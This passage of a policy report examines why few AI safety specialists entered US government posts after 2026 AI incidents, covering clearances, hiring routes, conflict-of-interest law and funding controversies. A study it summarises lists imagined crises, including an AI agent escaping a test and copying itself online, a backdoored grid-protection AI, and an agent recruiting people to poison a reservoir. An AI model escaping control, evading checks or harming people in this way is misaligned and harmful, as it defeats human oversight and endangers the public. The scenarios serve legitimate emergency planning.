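Specialists had a role after the incidents, but mostly outside government. In August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published reports on the Hugging Face breach. After Three Mile Island, the staff and consultants of a presidential commission did comparable work. There was no commission this time, so independent organisations did part of the work and OpenAI investigated itself.

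The accord could create more of this work, because it calls for outside reviews. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluators. Someone who would have applied to a government institute in 2024 might now have better prospects at an independent evaluator. But the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access and end the evaluations when they like. A government tester with legal powers wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill, although CAISSI also lacks such powers while the reviews are voluntary.

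Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what government testing is for if companies also set up their own evaluations and hire outside reviewers. One answer is that only the government can combine test results with classified intelligence and then restrict a model, so it still needs its own specialists. If the administration relies on the companies' reviewers instead, a warning shot could increase demand for AI safety specialists without increasing the number in government.

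Britain already had Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung in technical posts before the breach. A government that already employs specialists can respond to an incident by giving them more to do, in which case counting new appointments would understate their role.

### Explaining the absence of specialists

The simplest explanation is that Trump prefers insiders to AI safety specialists. He had been giving AI posts to insiders well before the incidents. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, his earlier advisers, were experts in technology investment, not in testing models. In the autumn, he shifted from investors towards lawyers and security officials. Even that shift may have had little to do with the incidents, because Sacks left when his time as a special government employee ran out and Krishnan was already planning to leave in June.

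Trump's views on policy support the same conclusion. He has ruled out federal regulation of AI and asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Clayton's views made him a natural choice to carry out that policy, and a specialist who wanted mandatory testing would have been a strange one. The European studies of technocrats suggested that leaders appoint experts who agree with what the leader has already decided to do, and this looks like an American example.

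A leader's preferences probably explain appointments to technical and advisory posts better than appointments to deciding ones. Even Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, who took severe risks from AI much more seriously, gave no strict specialist a deciding post. A different president might have added some AI safety researchers to the science council and kept Burns at CAISI, but is less likely to have asked one of them to lead the whole response.

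Framing AI as a national security issue also favoured insiders. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that choosing Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The framing extended beyond government. When OpenAI created a senior post for national security in November, it hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026).

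But the security framing can't explain every appointment, since Ferguson runs a consumer protection and competition agency and Kupor, a former venture capitalist, manages the civil service. A security framing also doesn't have to exclude specialists. A president could have looked for someone like Jason Matheny, who knew both intelligence work and catastrophic risks. The appointments may also partly cause the framing, since an intelligence chief who leads AI policy will tend to describe AI in terms of foreign adversaries.

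Perhaps the incidents were too small. The Hugging Face breach cost no lives, and most Americans didn't notice it in their daily lives. The outages also killed nobody, as far as the reports show, yet the White House replaced a senior official within about a week. The outages had stopped people from flying and using their bank accounts, and even some of Trump's allies accused officials of hiding the cause. So deaths may matter less than whether ordinary people feel the effects and start asking who is responsible. A comparable disruption from rogue AI agents might prompt a faster search for experts, though the job might still go to another cybersecurity executive.

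It could also be too early to tell. Clayton's appointment came about 12 weeks after the breach, more than twice the median for the earlier emergency appointments, so the administration had time to recruit an outsider if it had badly wanted one. But specialists have often risen later, as George Kistiakowsky did 21 months after Sputnik. Democrats critical of the current approach will also run Congress from January, and they can hold hearings, hire committee staff and make confirmations harder for Trump's other nominees. If Clayton's report in February leads Trump to hand the force's work to a new agency, it will need a chief scientist and people to run tests, and specialists have usually found new organisations the easiest to enter.

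## Clearances, hiring rules and conflicts of interest

If a president wanted an AI safety specialist in government, security officials would still have to decide whether that person could see classified information, personnel officials would need a legal way to employ them, and ethics officials would check whether they could profit from their own decisions. Insiders have usually been through these checks before. An outsider without a clearance can expect to wait about three and a half weeks to start unclassified work and about five months to see Top Secret information, even if everyone involved wants the appointment.

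### How someone gets a clearance

Nobody can apply for a security clearance on their own initiative. The process usually has these steps:

1. **Sponsorship.** A federal agency, or a company with a classified contract, puts someone forward for a job that needs access to secrets. A researcher who merely expects to be useful in a crisis can't get cleared in advance without a sponsor.
2. **Questionnaire.** The candidate lists past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Mistakes are costly. In the spring of 2026 investigators rejected 2.9 percent of cases at this stage, and each one took an average of 12.5 days to fix.
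3. **Investigation.** The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, does most of these. Its investigators check records and may interview relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbours.
4. **Adjudication.** An official weighs the results against 13 published guidelines and decides whether to grant the clearance. Some intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information, needs a further approval.
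5. **Interim access.** If the first checks are clean, an agency can grant a provisional clearance while the investigation continues.
6. **Transfer.** When a cleared person changes jobs, the new agency is supposed to accept the existing clearance.

The rejection figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials that oversees federal vetting.

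Interim access can save several months, but people who know the system told O'Brien, Williams and colleagues that some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. Their 2025 study, *Building AI Surge Capacity*, is the main source on how the US government could bring in AI experts during an emergency.

Agencies can also make a "preliminary determination", which lets someone start work before vetting is finished but doesn't by itself give access to classified files. About 80 percent of new workers start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of the agencies supplied data.

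The latest average times, in days, are:

| Stage | Secret level | Top Secret level | Cases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary determination | 11 | 24 | Agencies that reported, April to June 2026 |
| Investigation only | 57 | 82 | All cases, April to June 2026 |
| Whole process | 85 | 148 | Fastest 90 percent, January to March 2026 |
| Whole process, defence contractors | 197 | 243 | All cases, latest figures |

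The contractor figures come from the trade site ClearanceJobs. They look much worse than earlier figures partly because they include the slowest tenth of cases, which officials used to leave out. For contractors, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation (126 days against 97 at Top Secret level), so hiring more investigators would address less than half of the delay.

None of these numbers is very reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found significant problems with the government's clearance data, including a calculation error in the timeliness statistics and some unmeasured time at the start of the process (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). The council's two documents for spring 2026 give 67 and 60 days for what seems to be the same average. But errors of this size don't change the main comparison between people who need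 a new clearance and people who already have one.

Transferring an existing clearance takes up to two days within the Defense Department. Transfers between agencies can take weeks or months because agencies interpret the standards differently, so even a government insider can face a delay. The council doesn't yet have government-wide figures.

### Passports, drugs and debts

The citizenship requirement excludes the most people. Only US citizens can hold a clearance, although agencies can sometimes arrange limited access for others. A White House report cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that 59 percent of AI-related doctorates awarded by American universities in 2022 went to people who weren't citizens. Requiring clearances for emergency work therefore rules out a large part of the field.

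Foreign contacts take time to check, though they don't disqualify a citizen. AI researchers tend to have many, including co-authors, former students and relatives abroad. An adjudicator has to consider whether a foreign government could use any of these people to pressure the candidate.

Drug use is a particular problem for recruits from Silicon Valley. Most states have legalised marijuana in some form, but it remains illegal under federal law. Some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others overlook it after several years. An agency may make an exception for someone it badly needs, but these exceptions follow no consistent standard and probably cause delays.

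Clearance adjudicators look for unpaid debts, unfiled tax returns and wealth that the candidate can't explain, since these could suggest dishonesty or make a person vulnerable to bribery. A high salary from an AI company isn't a problem for the clearance, but it becomes one under the ethics rules.

The people who could relax these standards include two leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. As director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton sets vetting policy for jobs with access to secrets. Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), sets it for less sensitive jobs. If the force wanted AI safety researchers, its chair could, without a new law, press agencies to adopt one rule on past drug use or to accept each other's clearances.

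### Ways into a government job

Even if someone already holds a clearance, the government needs legal authority to employ them. Which authority it uses affects how soon they can start, how long they can stay and what they may do.

| Route | Who approves it | Time limit | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed post | The president and the Senate | Fixed terms at some regulators, otherwise none | Usually takes months |
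| White House staff | The president | None | Can't use powers that the law gives to an agency |
| Schedule A, critical hiring need | The agency | 30 days, renewable once | Too short for a long emergency |
| Expert or consultant | The agency | Up to two years if full-time, none if occasional | Can't do regular employees' work |
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the lender | Two years, renewable for two more | Closed to staff of for-profit companies |
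| Direct hire | The agency, with OPM's permission | None for permanent jobs | The agency normally has to advertise |
| Contractor | The agency's contracting officer | Set by the contract | Can't make decisions reserved for officials |
| Advisory committee | The president or an agency head | Usually set by the charter | Can only recommend |

Schedule A is a group of exceptions to competitive hiring. The one for critical needs might get someone into an agency within days or a couple of weeks. Another lets agencies employ university faculty for up to 130 working days a year, and OPM can create new exceptions without asking Congress. But agencies usually take three to six months to hire someone, even with their faster hiring authorities.

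Staff loans suit the nonprofits where many AI safety specialists work, such as METR and Redwood Research. Jason Matheny used one to bring Ben Buchanan into the Biden White House. The lender can keep paying the salary, so the loan may cost the government nothing. But the person must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days, which rules out independent researchers. The lender can also end the loan at any time, and an evaluator that had lent its best people might want them back in an emergency, when it would be busy too.

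An expert or consultant can come from anywhere, including an AI company. Pay can't exceed about $163,000 a year at 2025 rates, but the expert can waive it and keep drawing a salary from an outside employer. The agency has to show that the work differs from what its own staff do. That could be difficult at a testing centre, where an outside evaluator would probably do the same work as the staff.

An agency can give someone it hires by one of these routes the legal status of "special government employee" if it expects the person to work no more than 130 days in the next 365. Special government employees can keep an outside salary and face somewhat looser ethics rules. Most of them sit on federal boards. Between 2005 and 2014, the government had an average of only about 2,000 at a time who did not.

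The quicker routes mostly lead to posts with limited authority. Consultants can't make final policy decisions, people on loan can't supervise federal employees, and contractors can't direct them. The White House staff is the exception, because the president can create a job there, fill it the same day and let its holder speak for him. An outside specialist could therefore get a technical or advisory post fairly quickly by several routes, but would need the president's personal support to get one with decision-making power.

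British departments can also appoint someone for up to two years without an open competition, and ministers can choose special advisers with the prime minister's approval. Special advisers can't manage permanent civil servants, so in Britain too, the fastest political appointments are mainly advisory.

### Why shares in an AI company matter

The main conflict-of-interest law for officials is section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code. It is a criminal statute, and it covers special government employees as well as permanent staff. An official breaks it when all of the following are true:

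- They take part personally and substantially in a matter, which can include giving advice.
- The matter is specific, such as a contract, an investigation or a rule aimed at a small group of companies.
- They know that it would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or a company with which they are discussing a job.

An official can violate the conflict-of-interest law without acting corruptly or making any money. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five if the violation was wilful. The president and vice president are exempt.

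AI companies often pay their researchers partly in shares, so this law affects those researchers more than it affects academics. Ethics officials see a potential conflict as soon as someone receives an equity interest, even if it hasn't vested. If a researcher with shares in a company joined a government team investigating that company's model, the value of the shares could fall after a bad finding, or rise after a bad finding about a competitor.

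A researcher on leave from a company still has a conflict of interest after selling their shares, because their employer's financial interests count as their own. To investigate the company, they have to resign from it or get a waiver. Short appointments make government work attractive to these researchers, but also make this problem worse because the researchers plan to return to their employers.

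There are several ways to deal with a conflict, but each has a cost:

**Recusal** means the official stays out of matters that affect the company. This works in a large office with plenty of other business, but it is useless if the government hired the official to explain an incident involving their employer.

The official can divest by selling the shares. A permanent employee can get a certificate that defers the capital gains tax, but a special government employee can't. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell quickly, and few people would sell their largest asset for a month's work.

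**Waivers.** The official responsible for the appointment can grant a written waiver if they find that a conflicting interest is too small to affect the employee's integrity. For special government employees on advisory committees, the official only has to find that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

A leading researcher with several million dollars in shares would have trouble showing that the money was insignificant, but could plausibly meet the second waiver test by showing that the government needed their knowledge. The law therefore makes it easier to put that researcher on an advisory committee than in charge of testing.

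An expert who becomes a contractor, as Moncef Slaoui did when he joined the vaccine programme, is not subject to section 208. The agency must still ensure that the contractor's company doesn't gain an unfair advantage in later contracts. It must also have staff who know enough to challenge the contractor's advice, and an agency that calls in AI experts because it has none may lack such staff.

Former officials are also permanently barred from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interpret this so cautiously that they tell staff returning from government not to work on the same matter at all. A researcher who expects to spend years studying a major AI incident might therefore prefer to stay outside government.

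Well-connected people can get government work despite financial conflicts. The White House gave David Sacks two conflict-of-interest waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes military satellites, and Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the drone maker Anduril, to help lead a study of future warfare. SpaceX had won more than $8 billion in US defence contracts that year, according to WXXI News' *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026). The department wouldn't disclose whether the two men were special government employees or contractors, so outsiders couldn't tell which rules applied. It said the research organisation MITRE would be responsible for the recommendations and would apply safeguards.

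Democrats have made similar appointments. In 2023, under Biden, the lawyer Linda Lourie joined a Pentagon office that connects technology companies with investors while keeping her job at a consultancy that advises such companies. Vox's *This job shows the tricky relationship between the Pentagon and the private* reports that this was legal, but that special government employees have to disclose less to the public than regular employees do. Officials who want to appoint someone badly enough can usually find a way through the rules, so a safety researcher with shares needs an official willing to make that effort and defend the appointment afterwards.

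### An emergency reserve of AI experts

*Building AI Surge Capacity* is a joint project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. It starts from seven imagined crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years:

1. A company's model works out classified details of American satellite coverage from public information.
2. A military warning system sends out unreliable alerts and evades the requirement for two people to check them.
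3. A hostile state activates a hidden backdoor in an AI system that protects the power grid.
4. A cyber-espionage agent built by US intelligence escapes during a test and copies itself across the internet.
5. Hackers steal a model with strong biological design abilities and publish it.
6. Someone gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
7. A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to recruit people to put it in a reservoir.

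For each crisis, the study lists the types of expert a government would need. Specialists in evaluating models appear in all seven lists, and researchers who study how to understand and control AI systems appear in six. Specialists in safety standards and risk governance appear in only one. This is a good reason to want AI safety researchers in an emergency, but their role in the study is technical work, such as diagnosing and containing a failure. They would join larger teams that include people who know how agencies coordinate, and others would make the policy decisions.

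The study finds that most relevant experts are outside government, many of them at companies that can't use the loan programme. Clearances and conflicts of interest make them harder to hire. Personnel offices are also often understaffed and have trouble judging AI researchers, some of whom have no advanced degree. Agencies might compete for the same few people without knowing it. Once someone is hired, setting up building passes, computers and accounts normally takes a few weeks.

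Employers' interests are harder to predict. A company whose model caused the crisis might want its staff on the government's team, since this could limit its legal liability or the damage to its reputation. The government would need to be wary of such a company. A company still trying to contain the problem might refuse to release anyone.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that agencies list the AI experts they already have, sign contracts they can activate in an emergency, speed up clearances and improve their recruiting. They also recommend that Congress or OPM create a hiring authority for AI emergencies. Their most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps, whose members would get clearances in advance, keep their normal jobs and train together, perhaps twice a year. Members would serve as special government employees when called up.

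It is hard to decide where to put the corps. The White House has prestige, but a new administration could easily close a programme there. The Department of Homeland Security has experience with emergencies, but several researchers at AI companies told the study's interviewers they would be less likely to join a programme it ran. CAISI knows the field best but is small and already has too much to do.

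The cost of the reserve looks modest. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost about $1 million. Consultants' pay is capped at roughly $630 a working day. At that rate, two three-day exercises a year for all 200 would cost about $750,000, and calling up 50 of them for 30 working days would cost about $940,000. These figures leave out an office to run the corps, secure computers, travel and any extra pay that Congress allowed. Even with these, the total would be small compared with the cost of permanently employing 200 researchers at anything like their market salaries, though it would not be small compared with CAISI's $10 million budget.

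The idea is older than this study. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Matheny served, proposed a civilian reserve of technologists who would work for the government at least 38 days a year. House members introduced bills for a similar corps in 2021 and 2023, but neither became law. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its own reserve. They came from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, and were known for building products rather than studying severe risks.

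It is unclear whether any agency has adopted the 2025 recommendations as proposed. Some government actions overlap with them, such as the expansion of the US Tech Force, although that programme doesn't supply surge staff. Vetting has also become faster. The average time for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases fell from 220 days in summer 2025 to 148 in early 2026, still about twice the target of 75. However, these reforms apply to the whole federal workforce and began before the study. Investigators' caseloads were rising again by summer 2026, which could undo some of the improvement.

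### Three candidates

Consider three invented candidates, all US citizens, whom officials decide to recruit on the same day.

**The researcher** works at a large AI company, where she studies how to control AI agents. She owns $4 million of the company's shares and has never held a clearance.

**The analyst** works on AI emergency planning at a nonprofit think tank. His Top Secret clearance lapsed three years ago, and he owns no relevant shares.

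**The lawyer** worked in the White House and is now at a law firm. She has kept a Top Secret clearance through the Army Reserve and knows little about AI.

The calculation assumes that hiring and vetting begin at the same time and that the candidate can start work once both are finished. It allows two days of paperwork for a job the president fills himself, 14 days for a fast agency hire, loan or contract, and 90 days for a direct hire the agency has to advertise. These hiring times are optimistic assumptions, not official averages. Vetting takes 24 days for unclassified work and 148 days for Top Secret access (243 for a contractor), while transferring the lawyer's clearance takes two days.

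| Route | Researcher | Analyst | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House staff | Day 24 (148) | Day 24 (148) | Day 2 (2) |
| Existing presidential advisory council | Day 24 (148) | Day 24 (148) | Day 2 (2) |
| Schedule A, critical need | Day 24 (never) | Day 24 (never) | Day 14 (14) |
| Expert or consultant | Day 24 (148) | Day 24 (148) | Day 14 (14) |
| Loan from employer | Not eligible | Day 24 (148) | Not eligible |
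| Direct hire | Day 90 (148) | Day 90 (148) | Day 90 (90) |
| Contractor | Day 24 (243) | Day 24 (243) | Day 14 (14) |
| Senate-confirmed post | Months | Months | Months |

The first number is the day unclassified work starts, and the number in brackets is the day Top Secret work starts. "Never" means the job would end before Top Secret work could start. A critical-need appointment lasts at most 60 days, so one that began on day 24 would end by day 84, more than two months before the average clearance came through. This route only makes sense for unclassified work or for people who already have clearances.

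The analyst might do better than the table suggests, because investigators have already approved him once. But a clearance that has been inactive for more than 24 months generally needs renewing from scratch, so people who leave government have about two years to return easily. Officials who left with Biden in January 2025 and haven't held a cleared job since will reach that limit in January 2027, which will shrink the already small pool of specialists with recent government experience.

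The researcher's numbers are misleading in the other direction, because she could start a government job on day 24 and still not be allowed to work on the incident if her company caused it. Resigning would resolve the conflict from her employment but not from her shares, and selling those would cost her a lot for a temporary job. If officials need her on that incident, a contract is probably the fastest solution, but it would also give her the least authority of the three.

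The lawyer has an advantage by every hiring route open to her except Senate confirmation, which is slow for all three candidates. If all three are hired directly, they start unclassified work on the same day, but she can start Top Secret work 58 days before the others. Her advantage has nothing to do with the emergency. An official who has to fill a post by the end of the week might well choose her, ask the analyst for a memo and invite the researcher to a meeting.

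### What a president can bypass

The clearance delay is the easiest for a president to remove, because the Constitution gives him control over access to classified information and he can grant it without waiting for the usual investigation. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed a memorandum that gave interim Top Secret access, for up to six months, to everyone on a list from his White House counsel. He could do the same for a list of AI researchers. For White House jobs, the start dates in the table would then move up to about day two for all three candidates.

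The president has much less freedom with posts that need Senate confirmation. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, he can generally fill one temporarily only with the vacant post's first deputy, an official whom the Senate has confirmed for another job, or a senior employee who has spent 90 days at the agency. An outside specialist fits none of these categories. Acting appointments usually last no more than 210 days, though they can continue while the Senate considers a nominee.

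The same law probably explains why Clayton, a Senate-confirmed official, took over the cyber office temporarily in November. Kirsten Davies also held a confirmed post and would otherwise have been eligible to be acting director, but she was the nominee for the permanent job, and a nominee generally can't also hold the job temporarily. Clayton's appointment is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for insiders than it first appears.

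Giving new duties to someone already in office is faster still. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force needed no new clearance, confirmation or financial review to start. But appointing them this way left their powers in doubt. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed Clayton's appointment, complained that nobody knew what authority the new role would have.

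A president can't cancel section 208 by order, but his administration decides whether to waive it for its own appointees. Newspapers can publish these waivers, and the prospect of that publicity may do more than the legal test to deter him from allowing one, particularly if the appointee owns shares in a company that the public blames for the incident.

The law is less of an obstacle to filling technical posts than it seems. The director of CAISSI doesn't need Senate confirmation, and the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns and replaced him within days. A permanent director would eventually need a clearance to see the most sensitive test results, but could begin with unclassified work or get interim access. Clearance delays would be more serious for a team of 50 researchers than for one director, because a president is unlikely to intervene for each researcher.

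The rules therefore explain only part of what happened in 2026. About 84 days passed between the Hugging Face breach and the announcement of the Super Intelligence Force, close to the average time for a Secret clearance. An outsider whose clearance process began in mid-July might not have had Top Secret access before December. But the administration could have started the process in July, used interim access, or given a specialist an unclassified advisory role in which a clearance hardly mattered. Condoleezza Rice joined the force without holding any government post.

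## Public record, affiliation and personal relationships

Hiring rules limit who can take a government job, but no rule determines whom officials consider. That may depend on whom they already trust, what a candidate has said in public, or where the candidate used to work. Governments rarely publish shortlists, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from surveys about whom officials ask for advice, from people who found jobs in Washington, and from appointments that went wrong in public.

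### Whom officials ask

In 2019 the Public Affairs Council, an association for people who represent companies and other organisations to government, published an online survey of 173 congressional staff and federal employees. Federal watchdogs were the most trusted source, according to Associations Now (2019). About 80 percent of respondents trusted political information from trade associations, and 79 percent trusted think tanks. The think tanks where many AI safety specialists work therefore belong to a widely trusted group, but one trusted no more than the industry's own associations.

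Officials may not turn first to a source they trust. Sheril Kirshenbaum, a fisheries biologist who became a Senate staffer, interviewed 30 senior congressional staff for *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). Nearly all of them put party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists ahead of universities, think tanks and nonprofits. None would call a scientist first about a scientific question. One legislative director described relying on people they knew directly or through "a friends-of-friends sort of situation".

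Another interviewee spent whole days listening to people who claimed to have a crisis, and thought 95 percent of them weren't telling the truth. An AI safety specialist who warns of a catastrophe probably sounds much like these people. After an incident, staff can more easily tell the specialist apart from the others, but only if they remember who warned them.

Kirshenbaum's thirty interviews can't represent all of Congress, and her results support her own advice that scientists spend more time building relationships. Northwestern University (2025) reported a larger survey of 3,500 political elites and public servants, in which about 96 percent of Democratic elites trusted scientists at least partly to provide unbiased knowledge, compared with 63.7 percent of Republican elites. Staff from both parties told Kirshenbaum that scientists mostly visit Democratic offices, which can't help close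 that gap.

Even staff who use research mostly use it to defend positions they already hold, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*. Similarly, European prime ministers seem to have chosen economists who already agreed with them.

Working for a nonpartisan agency might help specialists with the trust problem. The Brennan Center reports that congressional staff across the political spectrum trust the agencies that support Congress. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) reports that one of these agencies, the Government Accountability Office, has expanded its science and technology team from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. A specialist who had worked there would have a record of advising both parties, which few people at AI safety nonprofits have.

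People who have found policy jobs describe a process almost as informal as James Killian's selection in 1957. Kumar Garg, who worked in Barack Obama's White House science office, told Schneider in the interview *Doing Big Things in Policy*, "I have never applied for a job that I have actually worked at." He got one fellowship by finding a government office that would take him if someone else provided the funding. Garg and another guest, Remco Zwetsloot, also discuss a "posting-to-policy" pipeline, in which people get noticed through what they write online. Both encourage people to enter public service, and the interview can't show how many others followed the same advice without finding a policy job.

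### When an early warning helps

Nate Soares, whose book with Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that AI could kill everyone, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After the Hugging Face breach and the resignation of the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon, he met with one representative, and others kept joining them. About six members of Congress came through, asking how much time they had and what they should do. This is Soares's own account, from a magazine article that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. His earlier warnings had clearly gained credibility with these lawmakers, but there is no report that anyone offered him a post.

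The warnings that led to appointments either were more specific, like Carlyle Michelson's warning about one kind of reactor leak, or came from people who were easier to appoint, like Ian Hogarth.

A public record can also count against a candidate. Few AI safety specialists have been publicly considered for senior posts, so most clear examples come from other fields.

A failed prediction does not always keep someone out of an advisory post. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and many researchers thought the warning had been exaggerated. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had publicly defended the decision, but he still got a seat on the National AI Advisory Committee in 2022.

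Jay Bhattacharya, a health economist at Stanford, made a much larger error in the other direction. In March 2020 he co-wrote an article raising the possibility that COVID-19 would kill only 20,000 to 40,000 Americans. More than a million died. He also campaigned against lockdowns, and Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), dismissed him and his co-authors in an email as "fringe epidemiologists". Bhattacharya became NIH director in 2025, probably helped by the same record that had made him unacceptable to an earlier administration.

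**Calls for a pause.** In March 2023, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. The British government later chose Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety, and Donald Trump put Musk in charge of cutting federal spending. Neither job involved deciding whether to pause AI. A signatory would have a harder time getting a job on AI policy under Jay Clayton, who has rejected a pause.

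About 1,300 employees of the leading US laboratories went on record on 28 July 2026 by signing Pacing the Frontier, a letter that asked the government to slow down the automation of AI development. An administration could easily search the signatures when it vets candidates. But if it rejected all the signatories, it would rule out many people with direct experience of the most advanced systems.

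**Partisan donations.** In May 2025, Trump withdrew the nomination of Jared Isaacman, an entrepreneur and private astronaut, to lead NASA. News reports cited his donations to Democrats, and Trump complained about them too, but they were already public when Trump first chose him. The more obvious change was that Isaacman's ally Elon Musk was leaving Washington. Trump nominated Isaacman again in November, and the Senate confirmed him in December.

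Neera Tanden failed to become budget director in 2021 because senators objected to her having insulted some of them on Twitter. President Joe Biden withdrew her nomination in March, made her a White House adviser in May, and later put her in charge of domestic policy. Jonathan Katz, the physicist whom the Energy Department dropped from the oil spill team over his essays, didn't have a president's support and wasn't given another job.

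These people are famous, and most had a powerful supporter, so their cases don't show how often a public record ruins someone's chances. An official who dislikes a candidate's old online posts can just not call, and nobody outside will know. But the cases suggest that a damaging record matters less when the person making the appointment agrees with the candidate, and more when the Senate has to vote.

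Specialists can make their record acceptable to more administrations without hiding what they think. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommends work that reduces AI risks and serves other political goals, such as better monitoring of AI abilities for national security. She insists that the overlap be genuine. A specialist who pretended to care about competition with China would create another embarrassing record.

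### Horizon fellows and their funding

Collin Burns apparently lost the CAISI directorship because of one former employer. Other specialists could face objections to whoever funded their training. The debate over such funding has mostly been about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that Zwetsloot co-founded. It trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work temporarily in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

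The controversy began with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had also funded Jason Matheny's think tank, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Each of the three senators who led on AI legislation for then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The fellow in another senator's office had come directly from OpenAI.

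Critics made several different objections:

- Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder had a policy interest. He called it a conflict of interest.
- David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, said the arrangement seemed designed to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy and AI companies, and wanted full disclosure.
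- Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that attention to distant catastrophes would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other existing harms. She also thought that licensing AI development, which people in the network supported, would protect the largest companies from competitors.

Zwetsloot replied that the programme didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows. Several congressional offices said their own senior staff supervised the fellows. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, promised that any profit from his investment in Anthropic would go to his philanthropic work.

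Politico did find a document that complicates the defence. As late as August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. But in the same document it welcomed "ideological diversity" and said applicants didn't need any particular worldview. This suggests that the founders hoped to attract people with their concerns, which is different from telling those people what to do once they reached Congress.

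The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. A source close to Horizon said fellows disagreed about chip controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

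The programme has grown quickly despite the criticism. The Horizon Institute for Public Service reported in a job advertisement that it had placed more than 80 fellows full-time since 2022, with another 35 due in 2026. It put its placement rate at 100 percent. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, found that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service, but said it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

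TechCongress, a similar programme that isn't focused on AI risk, has placed 140 people in congressional offices, and about two-thirds of its graduates go into public service or nonprofits, its founder told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026). Horizon's placement rate is impressive, but hosts can get a fellow without paying a salary. The better test is whether they later hire the same person at their own expense. Some have, including the Senate Commerce Committee, which hired its Horizon fellow full-time.

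Since 2023, people on the political right have also taken up the argument. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Open Philanthropy of funding a worldwide campaign with "propaganda money", according to Fortune (2025). His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways that could explain the gap, and the poll can't show that the foundation's grants contributed to it. Sacks considered the network an obstacle to the AI industry, whereas Raji had expected it to help the biggest companies.

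After the incidents of 2026, The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* examined the careers, funders and political donations of people behind the Pacing the Frontier letter. Some of the links are substantial, such as grants to the organisations that helped with the letter. Others are very weak. For example, the student paper counts an account on the effective altruism movement's online forum as evidence of a connection. It also traces one organiser's donation to a political committee that got most of its money from a group Anthropic funds.

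A busy official might not check which of these links matter. Horizon has still placed fellows in junior posts, even in Republican offices. The Washington Examiner describes two fellows who worked on chip controls, and both received offers to stay in government. The risk that such links block an appointment is probably greater for a director, because the appointment will attract reporters and the White House can veto it after an agency has chosen someone.

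### What a degree or a uniform is worth

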